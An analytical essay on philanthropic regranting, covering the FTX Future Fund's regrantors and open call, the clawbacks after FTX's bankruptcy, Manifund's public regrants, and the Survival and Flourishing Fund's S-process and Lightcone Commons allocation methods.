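Regrantors made 110 of the 119 grants under $50,000. Many of these paid for students to do a summer of research or for people to change careers, much like the LTFF's grants. They cost only about $2 million altogether. Regrantors also made most of the AI grants, while the open call did better in biosecurity, bringing in projects on protective equipment, on killing viruses with electromagnetic radiation and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

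Eleven grants of $500,000 or more, 7% of the total number, made up about $23 million of the $31 million regranted. The largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Another $2 million started the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, and $1 million was an investment in the prediction site Manifold Markets. The programme's success therefore depended heavily on those eleven projects.

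By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. The inactive ones may have been right to wait, since a regrantor who sees nothing worth funding should leave the money unspent, and many had held their budgets for only about ten weeks. But the trial therefore tested the judgement of perhaps a few dozen people. If a handful of them were unusually good, the results would be a poor guide to what would happen if a funder gave budgets to another hundred.

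More than half of the money went to staff-led grants, which the team didn't consider a test of anything new. These included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to make its own grants, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company working on a Covid-19 vaccine. William MacAskill, a member of the fund's team, had co-founded CEA. The team had expected the staff-led grants to be pretty good but thought that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones, and experience seemed to confirm this. If so, the grants' counterfactual impact depended on what those other funders did with the money they saved.

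### What the fund's verdicts show

The team reported that regranting had done better than expected at finding new opportunities and at avoiding harmful grants and personal quarrels. It had also started new projects and brought in new people, which the team called promising but too early to judge. Some regrantors said that having a budget had made them more ambitious and more willing to start things. These were all opinions of people involved in the programme, given a few months after it began.

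Beckstead and colleagues wrote that most regrants were opportunities the fund wouldn't have known about by default. They also wrote that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, measured in dollars, without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. Together, these statements suggest that the regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects that the fund would have liked but might otherwise have missed.

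The two statements also use different units. "Most regrants" is a count of grants, while the 80% is a share of spending and so depends mainly on the large grants. Since 110 of the 168 regrants were under $50,000, the unknown opportunities could all have been small ones. These small grants averaged about $18,000, so 85 of them, just over half of all regrants, would cost roughly $1.5 million, or 5% of the regranting money. If the fund would have refused every grant under $50,000 and about $4 million of mid-sized grants, it would still have agreed with 80% of the spending while rejecting more than 130 of the 168 grants. Nothing suggests that the staff disagreed with regrantors that often, but the published figures don't rule it out.

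Some of the larger regrants went to projects that the fund could easily have found on its own. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a highly cited 2016 survey of AI researchers. The update lists Manifold Markets both as a $1 million regrant and among the interesting applications to the open call. It doesn't explain how the regrant and the application were connected, but the fund evidently had another way of hearing about Manifold. A regrantor who only suggests a familiar name adds much less than one who finds a new organisation, and this matters most for the expensive projects.

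Neither statement shows how well the projects turned out. The fund and a regrantor could agree and both be wrong, and a project can be new to a funder because better-informed people have already turned it down. The fund didn't report separately on the remaining 20%, about $6 million, where the staff relied more on the regrantor. Those projects would have been the most useful cases, because if they had later done as well as the others, it would have suggested that regrantors knew something the staff didn't.

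The team also said that it spent less than half as much of its own time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. This looks like a real saving in staff time, but the comparison leaves out the regrantors' time. One reader asked whether a related comparison in the update included that time, and another pointed out that the open call also took more work from applicants. Time per dollar also makes any programme with a few very large grants look efficient. If every regrant took the staff equally long to check, leaving out the eleven largest would make the time per dollar about 3.6 times higher. Leaving out the open call's largest grants would raise its figure too, but by less.

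### What the open-call scores predicted

The open call gave people three weeks to apply, and more than 1,700 did. The fund advertised it widely on Twitter and published lists of projects it wanted someone to start. It hoped to attract company founders and others from outside the effective altruism movement, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or already working on the same problems. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, although the fund preferred projects that could start small and grow.

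A commenter on the update thought three weeks was too short for a fair test. Someone with a full-time job would have had to hear about the call, think of a project and write a convincing proposal in that time. Another commenter, who knew the movement and followed FTX's founder on Twitter, hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April, after applications closed. So the disappointing response is only weak evidence that open applications can't attract newcomers. The LTFF, which accepted applications all year, gave people much longer to find it.

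A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. The fund said that 43% scored at least 4, of which it funded 9%, and that 20% scored at least 6, of which it funded 18%. For 1,700 applications, these percentages give roughly the following numbers:

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 340 | 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but below 6 | 391 | 5 | 1% |
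| Below 4 | 969 | 3 | 0.3% |

The two lower counts could be off by several grants, because the published percentages are rounded. Even so, almost nine in ten funded projects came from the top fifth of applications. An application with a high first score was about fourteen times as likely to be funded as one in the middle group.

These figures aren't enough to establish that the reviewers were good at recognising strong projects, because the first score probably influenced how closely anyone else looked at an application. The staff could quickly reject most proposals as unrelated to the fund's goals, and then spent much of their time arguing about borderline ones. If a first reviewer wrongly gave an excellent project a 2, it would probably have received no money and little further attention, and the mistake would never have appeared in the figures.

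Finding out whether the scores predicted success would require checking years later what applicants had achieved, including those the fund rejected. Even comparing the 69 funded projects would be difficult because about 61 had scores of 6 or more. The scores might separate hopeless applications from plausible ones and still be useless for choosing among the plausible ones. The fund rejected more than four fifths of the applications that scored at least 6, so most of the staff's work went into choosing among plausible projects.

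The team thought the call had taken about twice as long as it had hoped. It still considered the call a reasonable return on its time and money, but it estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the same amount of time. It had no plans for another call in the next few months. If it ran another, it would spend less effort on borderline cases and let regrantors or outside contractors do more of the reviewing.

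### The dispute over secret regrantors

When the fund launched, it said in reply to a question that it had no plans to name its regrantors. In July 2022 a reader of the June update asked for a list of the regrantors' email addresses, sorted by interest, and several others objected.

The main worry was lobbying. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter on the update, expected that requests for money would overwhelm any regrantor whose name was public. Another commenter imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's whole blog to design a project that would appeal to them. The same commenter thought regrantors would start to suspect the motives of everyone they met, and said a former grantmaker had told him that flattery was one reason for leaving the job. Linch Zhang, of the LTFF, wasn't sure that this was worse than the way people already treated anyone with influence in the movement.

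Ryan Carey raised a more serious danger. With a public list, the promoter of a harmful project could keep asking regrantors until one agreed. Suppose each regrantor has a 2% chance of mistakenly supporting such a project. If the promoter knows five of them, the chance that at least one says yes is about 10%. If the promoter can ask 100, and they judge independently, the chance is 87%. When any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The LTFF's committee had some protection because one manager's very low score could get a proposal rejected. The Future Fund relied on its staff's veto, and how well that worked depended on how much the staff could learn about a project in 72 hours.

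Secrecy also had drawbacks. Regrantors' local knowledge came from knowing people, and the fund had encouraged them to look for good work within their own networks, which included friends, former colleagues and social acquaintances. The staff screened for conflicts of interest, but outsiders could not check that screening without knowing who had recommended whom. Even a commenter who favoured secrecy accepted that it risked nepotism, too little accountability and more competition for social status in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people in the movement live.

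The problem grew when the fund stopped taking open applications. Someone who knew nobody in the movement could have applied in March, but by July they had to hope that a regrantor would come across their work. Zhang advised people in this position to apply to the LTFF, which he said had more capacity to assess them than many individual regrantors. The secrecy was therefore easier to defend while another fund accepted applications from strangers.

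As a compromise, one commenter suggested that regrantors anonymously publish descriptions of what they wanted to fund, with a form for applicants. This would have let outsiders apply without revealing regrantors' names, but it would have done little to expose favouritism. The fund could also have named the regrantor after each grant, which would have allowed scrutiny but encouraged lobbying for the next grant. Manifund later chose openness and publishes the regrantor's name and written reasons for each grant.

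### The bankruptcy and its effect on grantees

FTX collapsed in early November 2022. On 10 November, the Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter (Fortune, 2022). They apologised and wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

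Some grantees had already changed their lives because of the money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, by a researcher who received $33,000 through a regrantor, mentions someone who had quit a job and moved to another country, expecting FTX's support to continue. Regranting was good at persuading people to make such changes quickly, which made the sudden loss of funding more painful. Other funders could replace only some of the money, and the LTFF was raising its funding bar that month.

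Grantees who had been paid risked having to give the money back. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate gathers whatever assets it can for the people the company owes. In the United States, the estate can sue to recover money that the company gave away before it failed, even if the recipients knew nothing about any fraud. These recoveries, known as clawbacks, were especially hard on charities, which might have spent the money long before anyone asked for it back.

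The largest settlement was with two charities, one British and one American, both named Effective Ventures, which hosted CEA and several other projects. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that FTX asked a Delaware judge in November 2023 to approve the American charity's payment. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* puts the two charities' combined repayment at $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The charities said the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who supported using it this way. They also announced that they would turn their projects, including CEA, into independent organisations.

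Habryka drew attention to the court filing in *Habryka's quick takes*, where commenters discussed its contents. Most of the American charity's money had been for CEA and Longview, with about $750,000 for the LTFF. The estate gave up its claim to roughly $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019 in return for all the 2022 money. According to the filing, suing the many smaller recipients of the charity's regrants would have cost more than it was worth.

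Other recipients got different terms:

- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had received $1.25 million. In ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It had spent little of the grant and had other supporters, and by 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs.
- GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it to charities in global health. The estate proposed that each of the two repay half, minus costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, which protected the charities it had supported from having to repay anything.
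- The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, went to court. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says* reports that the estate sued it for $5 million and that it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the money had never belonged to the bankrupt estate. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) dates the complaint to May 2024 and lists Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation Habryka runs, as another defendant.

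Most individual grantees had much less to fear, since a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour would use up a $33,000 claim in 33 hours. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024 and that the estate apparently hadn't asked to extend it. Anyone who had neither been sued nor agreed to give the estate more time was probably safe. Recipients outside the United States could be an exception, and one in New Zealand was still waiting for that country's six-year limit to pass.

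The researcher with the $33,000 had about a fifth of it left when FTX failed. She spent months trying to return it, but the estate didn't answer her emails, so she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks. She argued that other grantees should give up money they hadn't yet spent or earned, unless that would cause them serious hardship. One commenter would have been stricter with charities than with individuals, because an individual who does the work gives up the chance to earn money elsewhere.

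None of this is evidence against regranting as a way to choose projects, since FTX's fraud would have ruined a fund run by a committee just as thoroughly. It does show the danger of relying on one donor, because the more than 100 regrantors brought a variety of opinions to the fund but their grantees all depended on the same company.

The bankruptcy also ended the evaluation. The team had planned a systematic review of the programme and its grants for October, when more of the new projects would have had results. It was also working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all its grants. The team resigned within weeks of the planned review, and nobody at the fund published the results. Manifund still cites the fund's opinion that regranting was the most promising method it tried, which the team formed less than three months after giving most regrantors their budgets.

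## Public regranting on Manifund since 2023

Manifund began regranting in July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed. An anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's programme provided about $1.5 million for a new one. Like the Future Fund, Manifund gave each regrantor an individual budget, but it publishes details that the Future Fund kept secret: who made each grant, who received it, how much it was for and the regrantor's reasons.

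### From proposal to payment

The donor first divides the money among regrantors. A regrantor may approach someone with an offer or pick from the proposals posted on Manifund's website, where members of the public can also comment and give money. The regrantor chooses an amount and writes an explanation. Staff check that the project is genuine, legal and within the charity's purposes. Under Manifund's rules, they can veto any grant, but they defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement. They then credit the money to the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it. At launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

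One of the largest early grants went to Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher. In 2023 he was supervising projects in MATS, a training programme for such researchers, and the participants badly needed money for computing. Perez mentioned this to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor who had worked on the Future Fund's team. A couple of days later, Aschenbrenner explained in a public comment why he was giving $200,000.

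Manifund's review of 2023 reprints his reasons. He called the projects "worthwhile empirical research directions" and praised Perez's ability to get things done. His reservation was that the participants were "probably pretty junior", so much of the benefit might be their own training. He gave heavy weight to Perez's enthusiasm for the projects. Because these reasons are public, readers can see that the grant was largely a bet on Perez, and can disagree with it. Two months later, after seeing progress and hearing that the team was still short of money, he gave another $200,000.

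### Regrantors and budgets, year by year

| Period | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | Up to about $400,000 for five of them, about $50,000 for the other 11 | About $1.9M |
| 2024 to March 2025 | No separate figure | No separate figure | About $1.2M |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0M |
| 2026 programme | Not settled | $50,000–$200,000 proposed | $2–5M sought |

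The $1.2 million in the second row is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other two periods from the total for all regrants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of every regrant, put that total at $5.1 million in 331 grants by July 2026. These sums cover only regranting. The rest of the roughly $13 million that Manifund has moved since January 2025 came through its other programmes and from people giving directly to projects.

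The donor picked the five large regrantors for 2023, and Manifund picked the small ones. Most of the large regrantors were too busy to look for projects, and $400,000 wasn't enough to make them rearrange their work. The exception was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who made nine grants. Much of the money was still unspent in December, when three of the five recommended more grants than the pool could cover, so Manifund had to refuse two that it would normally have approved. Its staff reasonably concluded that the regrantors could have found equally good or better opportunities earlier in the year.

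The 2025 programme also depended on a few people. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced don't appear in the dashboard's list of 146 grants. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluation group METR, together gave about $800,000, or 40% of the total. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants worth about $215,000, slightly more than the $200,000 Nanda gave in one grant to Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI. About half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, and the ten largest made up 43% of the money.

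Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* asks donors for at least $2 million and ideally $5 million. The minimum would pay for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* has a different plan for the first $2 million, with $50,000 for each of 34 named people, not all of whom had agreed. Manifund has also invited people to join as self-funded regrantors if they have at least $50,000 of their own to give away. It handles their contracts and payments, which is useful because many donors' charitable accounts can't pay individuals.

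### How the regrantors found projects

Becker gave away about $51,000 in eight grants in 2023 and described the experience in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He estimated that the work would normally have taken him 59 hours, with a plausible range of 42 to 85, which means he granted about $860 per hour of work. At the rate Muehlhauser stated, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would grant $51,000 in less than half a day. Manifund's regrantors in 2023 were volunteers, so their time cost the donor nothing, but most of them had other important work to do.

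The Future Fund had hoped that regrantors would find people through their networks. Manifund has never published the share of money that went to people the regrantor already knew, and the cases vary. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland before giving $100,000 to what became Timaeus, Hoogland's research organisation. Adam Gleave, who also worked for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), gave $10,500 to a former student. But the two grants that Becker credited to his network or to private knowledge made up only a third of his spending, and Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave half of his budget to proposals that strangers had posted on the site.

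Becker thought his returns fell sharply after the first $10,000 or so. Beyond that, he wrote, donors were betting on his taste and no longer on anything he alone knew. His best grant, which he knew he wanted to make from the first day, was $7,200 for Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who was looking for jobs and unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his experiments. Chen disagreed and thought most small regrantors could spend $200,000 to $500,000 a year well. Becker replied that over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, the LTFF and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, none of which seemed to him to need regranting specifically.

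This disagreement matters for Manifund's plans to grow. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. If Becker is right, a donor with $2 million should prefer 34 small budgets to 10 large ones, but if Chen is right, the donor should find the best few regrantors and give them much more.

### The grants that staff liked least

In 2025 Jesse Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, reviewed six past regrants. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, praised three of them: Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and a survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. He thought the other three were poor fits for regranting:

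- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research institute, for a new test of AI abilities. The proposal was confidential, so outsiders could learn little about it. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies train more capable AI.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. A donor who wanted to support his organisation could have done so without Manifund.
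- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation. Its leaders were inexperienced for how fast it was growing, a concern that Gleave had raised himself.

These three grants cost $550,000, about a tenth of everything regrantors have given. The three that Richardson liked cost about $190,000. Chen said he wasn't calling any of the grants bad. They were mostly large, from one very busy regrantor, and for organisations that already had plenty of money, so another funder could have provided most of what they added. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, and Gleave still supported his grant because few European policy groups had achieved as much and SaferAI couldn't take money from Coefficient. Nanda had helped to fund Leech's survey but was less impressed by it than Richardson was.

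By Chen's standard, the 2025 programme didn't improve much. Its largest recipients included Forethought ($365,000) and Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000). Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000 and admitted it wasn't the kind of thing he had wanted to fund with his budget.

### Whether public reasons improve decisions

The best evidence that they do is Becker's account of his own behaviour. He had previously given to charity without much concern for the result. As a regrantor, he felt responsible for whether projects happened, and he didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers. He thought this social pressure sharpened his thinking more than the larger sums did.

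Publicity also lets people object to Manifund's choices. When the programme launched, an anonymous commenter pointed out that Rachel Weinberg, one of the regrantors, was the partner of Manifund's founder and had no record of making grants. Chen answered that he and Weinberg, who built the website, each had $50,000 so they could test it as users. Weinberg agreed that the choice looked bad but thought it had made the site better. Some readers were not convinced by these replies.

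Other funders read the reasons too. Coefficient gave Leech's survey another $5,000 after one of its grantmakers saw it in a Manifund post. Hoogland was fairly sure that the public comments about Timaeus had helped him win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). This helps grantees, but it spreads the regrantor's opinion whether or not it is right. Richardson counted four regrantors' support for Timaeus as further evidence that experts thought it worth funding. Yet Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Their support was therefore much weaker evidence than two independent judgements would have been. The LTFF had a similar problem, because its managers could read the investigator's write-up before they voted.

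The main argument against publishing reasons is that it discourages candour. Manifund's dashboard displays the opening lines of regrantors' comments on its eight largest projects of 2025. Nearly all of these lines are praise, and six of the 25 contributions have no comment displayed. Aschenbrenner and Gleave mentioned weaknesses, so candour is possible. But a regrantor who thinks a grantee is disorganised has good reason not to say so where the grantee's next employer can read it, whereas an LTFF manager could tell colleagues in private.

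It is less clear that publicity discourages risky grants. Regrantors have openly paid for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI ($100,000), a musical about AI safety ($10,000) and research on how AI systems might deal with agents they can never communicate with ($80,000), all of which a cautious institution might be embarrassed to fund. Publicity seems to exclude private projects more than strange ones. Manifund tells people with sensitive proposals to apply elsewhere, and one early commenter worried about a request on the site that involved medical expenses. Privacy may matter to quite a few applicants, since many LTFF grantees asked to be left out of its public reports.

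Nobody has compared public and private decisions on the same proposals. Publishing their reasons probably makes some regrantors more careful, and it certainly helps outsiders judge the programme, but outsiders can learn little from those reasons about what regrantors dislike.

### Whether speed adds value

Fast grant decisions matter when applicants have a deadline. In 2023 Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who specialised in biosecurity, gave $41,700 for a proposal to the British government on detecting diseases and on killing germs with ultraviolet light. The applicants had to finish it by October, so a committee that took two months to answer would have been no use to them.

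Most cases are harder to judge because someone else might have paid later. Suppose a regrantor gives $100,000 for a year's research that a slower funder would have paid for four months later. The grant lets the research start four months earlier and frees $100,000 of the slower funder's money for something else. The value of the donor's money is the value of the earlier start plus the value of whatever the slower funder does with the $100,000 it saved. Little is lost if that funder has other excellent projects waiting, but if it would leave the money unspent, the donor has paid $100,000 just for the earlier start.

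Timaeus seems close to this example. Hoogland said the $143,200 from four regrantors let his team start months sooner. SFF later gave $500,000, and Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found the other funding even without the regrants. He still valued the earlier start because AI was advancing quickly. Apollo's case is weaker because regrantors gave it $335,000 after it had raised $2 million from Coefficient and SFF.

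Manifund knows about this problem and tells regrantors that its donors don't want to replace Coefficient's money. It prefers grants to people the large funders haven't heard of or can't support for reputational reasons. Some of the 2025 grants also went to organisations that were running out of money, including $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. But Forethought and Lightcone together received a quarter of that programme's money, and getting a decision within days probably mattered little to either. Their supporters mostly argued that they did good work and that other funders gave them too little.

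Fast payment doesn't guarantee a fast decision. Chen remembered a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which every regrantor thought the projects were obviously good but waited for another to pay. Manifund also has more competition than it did in 2023, when many applicants were stuck in other funders' queues. Manifund's *Find funding fast* recommends two other quick funders, BlueDot's rapid grants and AISTOF. A grant that saved a project three months in 2023 might save it only a few weeks now.

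### What Manifund has published about results

Most of Manifund's evidence is about its successes. *Regranting in 2026* describes six "top hits", including Timaeus, Long's work and Apollo, and reports what the grantees did next and how much money they raised. The six cost about $740,000, or 14% of the regranting budget. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based. This can be true only if the successes were worth more than the whole budget and depended on the regrants.

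Manifund tries to show this for Timaeus, which merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats donations like shares in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since 2023.

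The conclusion depends heavily on the 20%. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14% of the credit, its regrants would no longer cover the whole budget. The calculation also measures success by how much money a later funder gave, which isn't the same as reducing the risk from AI. It gives the regrantors a full share of Timaeus's growth, although Manifund's reviewer thought Timaeus would probably have been funded without them. Their fair share is the value of Timaeus starting several months earlier, which could be large but which nobody has estimated.

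The anonymous donor reviewed the programme in September 2023 and thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund's staff also thought the quality was high, but acknowledged that they found it hard to judge grants made by people who knew more than they did. They haven't published a follow-up of all 331 grants, a list of failures or a comparison with the proposals regrantors turned down.

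## The S-process: combining several evaluators' priorities into grants

In the S-process, several evaluators read and debate the same applications. Each evaluator then directs a share of the donor's money instead of voting, and an algorithm allocates that share to the projects the evaluator values most. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the method with Tallinn and Habryka. Habryka's Lightcone Commons adapts it for many donors.

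### How an SFF round works

Every application to SFF is also a request for a speculation grant. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the people, called speculators, who can approve these advances from budgets they hold. Most projects get the money within a month of approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* lists about 20 speculators with roughly $10 million between them, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the programme's 2025 budget at $16 million.

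Speculators also largely decide which projects get a full evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Evaluators can add an application without one, but they rarely do. Anyone with a charitable host or a company can apply, but a newcomer usually has to convince a speculator to get a full evaluation.

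For each project, an evaluator, whom SFF calls a "recommender", draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A laboratory's first $20,000 might pay for a researcher it badly needs, while its third $20,000 might only buy better equipment. The algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn. On each turn, it gives some of that evaluator's money to the project where they think the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

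Suppose Ann and Ben each have $60,000 to spend in steps of $20,000. These invented numbers show how much each of them values the first, second and third $20,000 a project receives, whoever gives it.

| Project | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 9, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Report | 5, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Course | 1, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 1 |

Ann goes first and funds the laboratory, then Ben funds the course. On her second turn Ann funds the laboratory again, because its second step is worth 6 to her and the report's first step only 5. Ben funds the course again. On her third turn Ann funds the report, which is worth 5 to her, because the laboratory's third step is worth only 3. Ben gives his last $20,000 to the laboratory, since he values its third step at 2 and the course's third step at 1. The laboratory receives $60,000, the course $40,000 and the report $20,000, even though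 Ben thinks the report is worthless.

The evaluators look at simulated results like these, vote on which projects to discuss, and redraw their curves if they change their minds. Tallinn also draws a curve for each evaluator to show how much he values giving that person another dollar to direct. If he trusted Ann more than Ben, she would have the larger budget. He makes the final decision, and can change the amounts or fund something the evaluators didn't recommend. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The evaluators recommended $223,000 for the group.

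SFF subtracts any speculation grant from the final amount. If a project has already received $20,000 and the evaluators recommend $165,000, it gets another $145,000. If they recommend less than the advance, the project keeps the advance. Speculators, who like the evaluators were allocating Tallinn's money, had given one laboratory at the Australian National University $480,000, 15 times the $32,000 the evaluators recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That gap was more than half of the $850,000 in advances that exceeded the evaluators' recommendations that year.

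### Where SFF's money went

| Round | Forecast | Recommended | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $18.8M, of which $9.6M came through Lightspeed Grants | 6 for SFF's part |
| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19.0M | 12 |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.3M | 12 |
| 2026 | $20M–$40M | About $63M | 12 planned |

The 2026 forecast also covered three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, whose results SFF expected to announce by the end of November. The forecast listed Tallinn as the only funder, and Dustin Moskovitz's $29 million accounts for much of the difference. Round totals leave out some of SFF's giving. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* lists figures from the fund's homepage that total about $152 million for 2019–2025, including $41 million for 2024, more than twice that year's round.

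Lightspeed Grants, in the table's first row, was a separate programme that used the same software. Tallinn was the largest donor to both in 2023, and many projects applied to both. Lightspeed therefore settled its amounts first, and SFF used them as inputs to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone. Lightspeed awarded $401,627 to Palisade Research, an AI safety group, and SFF then awarded it $164,000. Lightspeed also backed many individual researchers, some with only a few thousand dollars.

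Since 2024, SFF has divided its evaluators into three tracks, with six people on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track and three on the Freedom Track. The Fairness evaluators look for ways AI could help people with little power, and the Freedom evaluators focus on AI concentrating authority in governments or companies. Evaluators on any track can fund any eligible project. In 2025 the fund expected the Freedom evaluators to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $14.0 million, or about $4.7 million each. The Main Track evaluators directed $15.0 million, or $2.5 million each, and the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million in total.

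The track names are a poor guide to what the money paid for. Applicants can mark their projects as relevant to freedom, fairness or both, but more than half of the 2025 money went to projects marked as neither. SFF clearly funds mostly AI work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of the total, or about $29.5 million, went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. These percentages are approximate because they rely on sorting 89 funded organisations by what their websites say.

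A project's total can change greatly from one round to the next. SFF recommended $54,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025. The Freedom Track provided $1,561,000 of the 2025 total, and at least two of its three evaluators had served on the same track the year before. The evaluators had much more money to direct in 2025. MIRI had also asked for most of its money as a matching pledge, and SFF's algorithm favoured such requests because they could bring in donations from others.

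### What Lightcone Commons changed

Participants in Lightcone Commons submit a ranking instead of a set of curves. Habryka (2026, *Lightcone Commons*) calls this a "funding order". An evaluator might fund project Alpha until it has $100,000, then fund Alpha and Beta together until Gamma becomes equally attractive, and so on until the money runs out. Donors can also rank projects, or they can rank evaluators and let them choose the projects. A donor might follow evaluator Alice's order for the first $500,000, then split the next $500,000 between Alice's order and Bob's.

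The ranking is enough to allocate one person's money. Ann would have made the same grants if she had valued the laboratory's first $20,000 at 90 instead of 9. Numbers are useful when a fund averages several people's opinions, as SFF does for a small part of its money.

Habryka expects donors to need two or three hours per round if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about ten if they have to find one, and about fifty if they want to choose projects themselves. Donors commit no money in advance and can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before deciding how much to give. This arrangement should suit newly rich AI company employees, who may have a lot to donate and very little time.

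The new platform also dropped several of SFF's rules. Projects don't need a speculation grant, evaluators don't have to attend meetings, there are no tracks, and individuals can apply without already having a charity to host them. Matching pledges get no automatic boost. Evaluators must instead judge how much outside money a pledge would attract, which seems an improvement. In 2025, SFF offered the Centre for the Governance of AI 25 cents for every dollar it raised from other donors, up to $696,000, so the centre had to raise about $2.8 million to claim the full amount. If it would have raised that money anyway, the pledge attracted nothing extra and didn't deserve a boost.

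Evaluators no longer have to look at every application either. In 2026, SFF asked each evaluator for about 30 hours of work, and more than 200 applications had passed the speculators' filter. An evaluator who read them all would have had about nine minutes for each, even with no meetings or write-ups. On Lightcone Commons, a biosecurity specialist can skip the AI proposals and spend longer on the rest.

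The drawback is that some applications may get no serious attention. Lightcone's staff read each one first and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter on the launch announcement asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. They probably will to some extent, because evaluators who can skip applications will be tempted to start with the highest-rated ones.

### How funders split the cost, and why one might hide its interest

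When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose funder A is giving $3 million and funder B $1 million. A wants project Alpha to receive $100,000, and B wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. Only B wants the next $50,000, so B pays all of it, which brings B's total to $75,000 as well.

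A could instead leave Alpha out of its funding order:

| | A pays | B pays | Alpha receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both list Alpha | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Only A hides its interest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Only B hides its interest | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If B is sure to pay, A does better by hiding. Alpha gets the same amount, and A has $75,000 left for projects that nobody else likes. B has to pay the extra $75,000, so the projects at the bottom of B's list lose funding. But if both funders hide, each expecting the other to pay, Alpha gets nothing. Lightcone Commons acknowledges the general problem on its website, saying that in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last".

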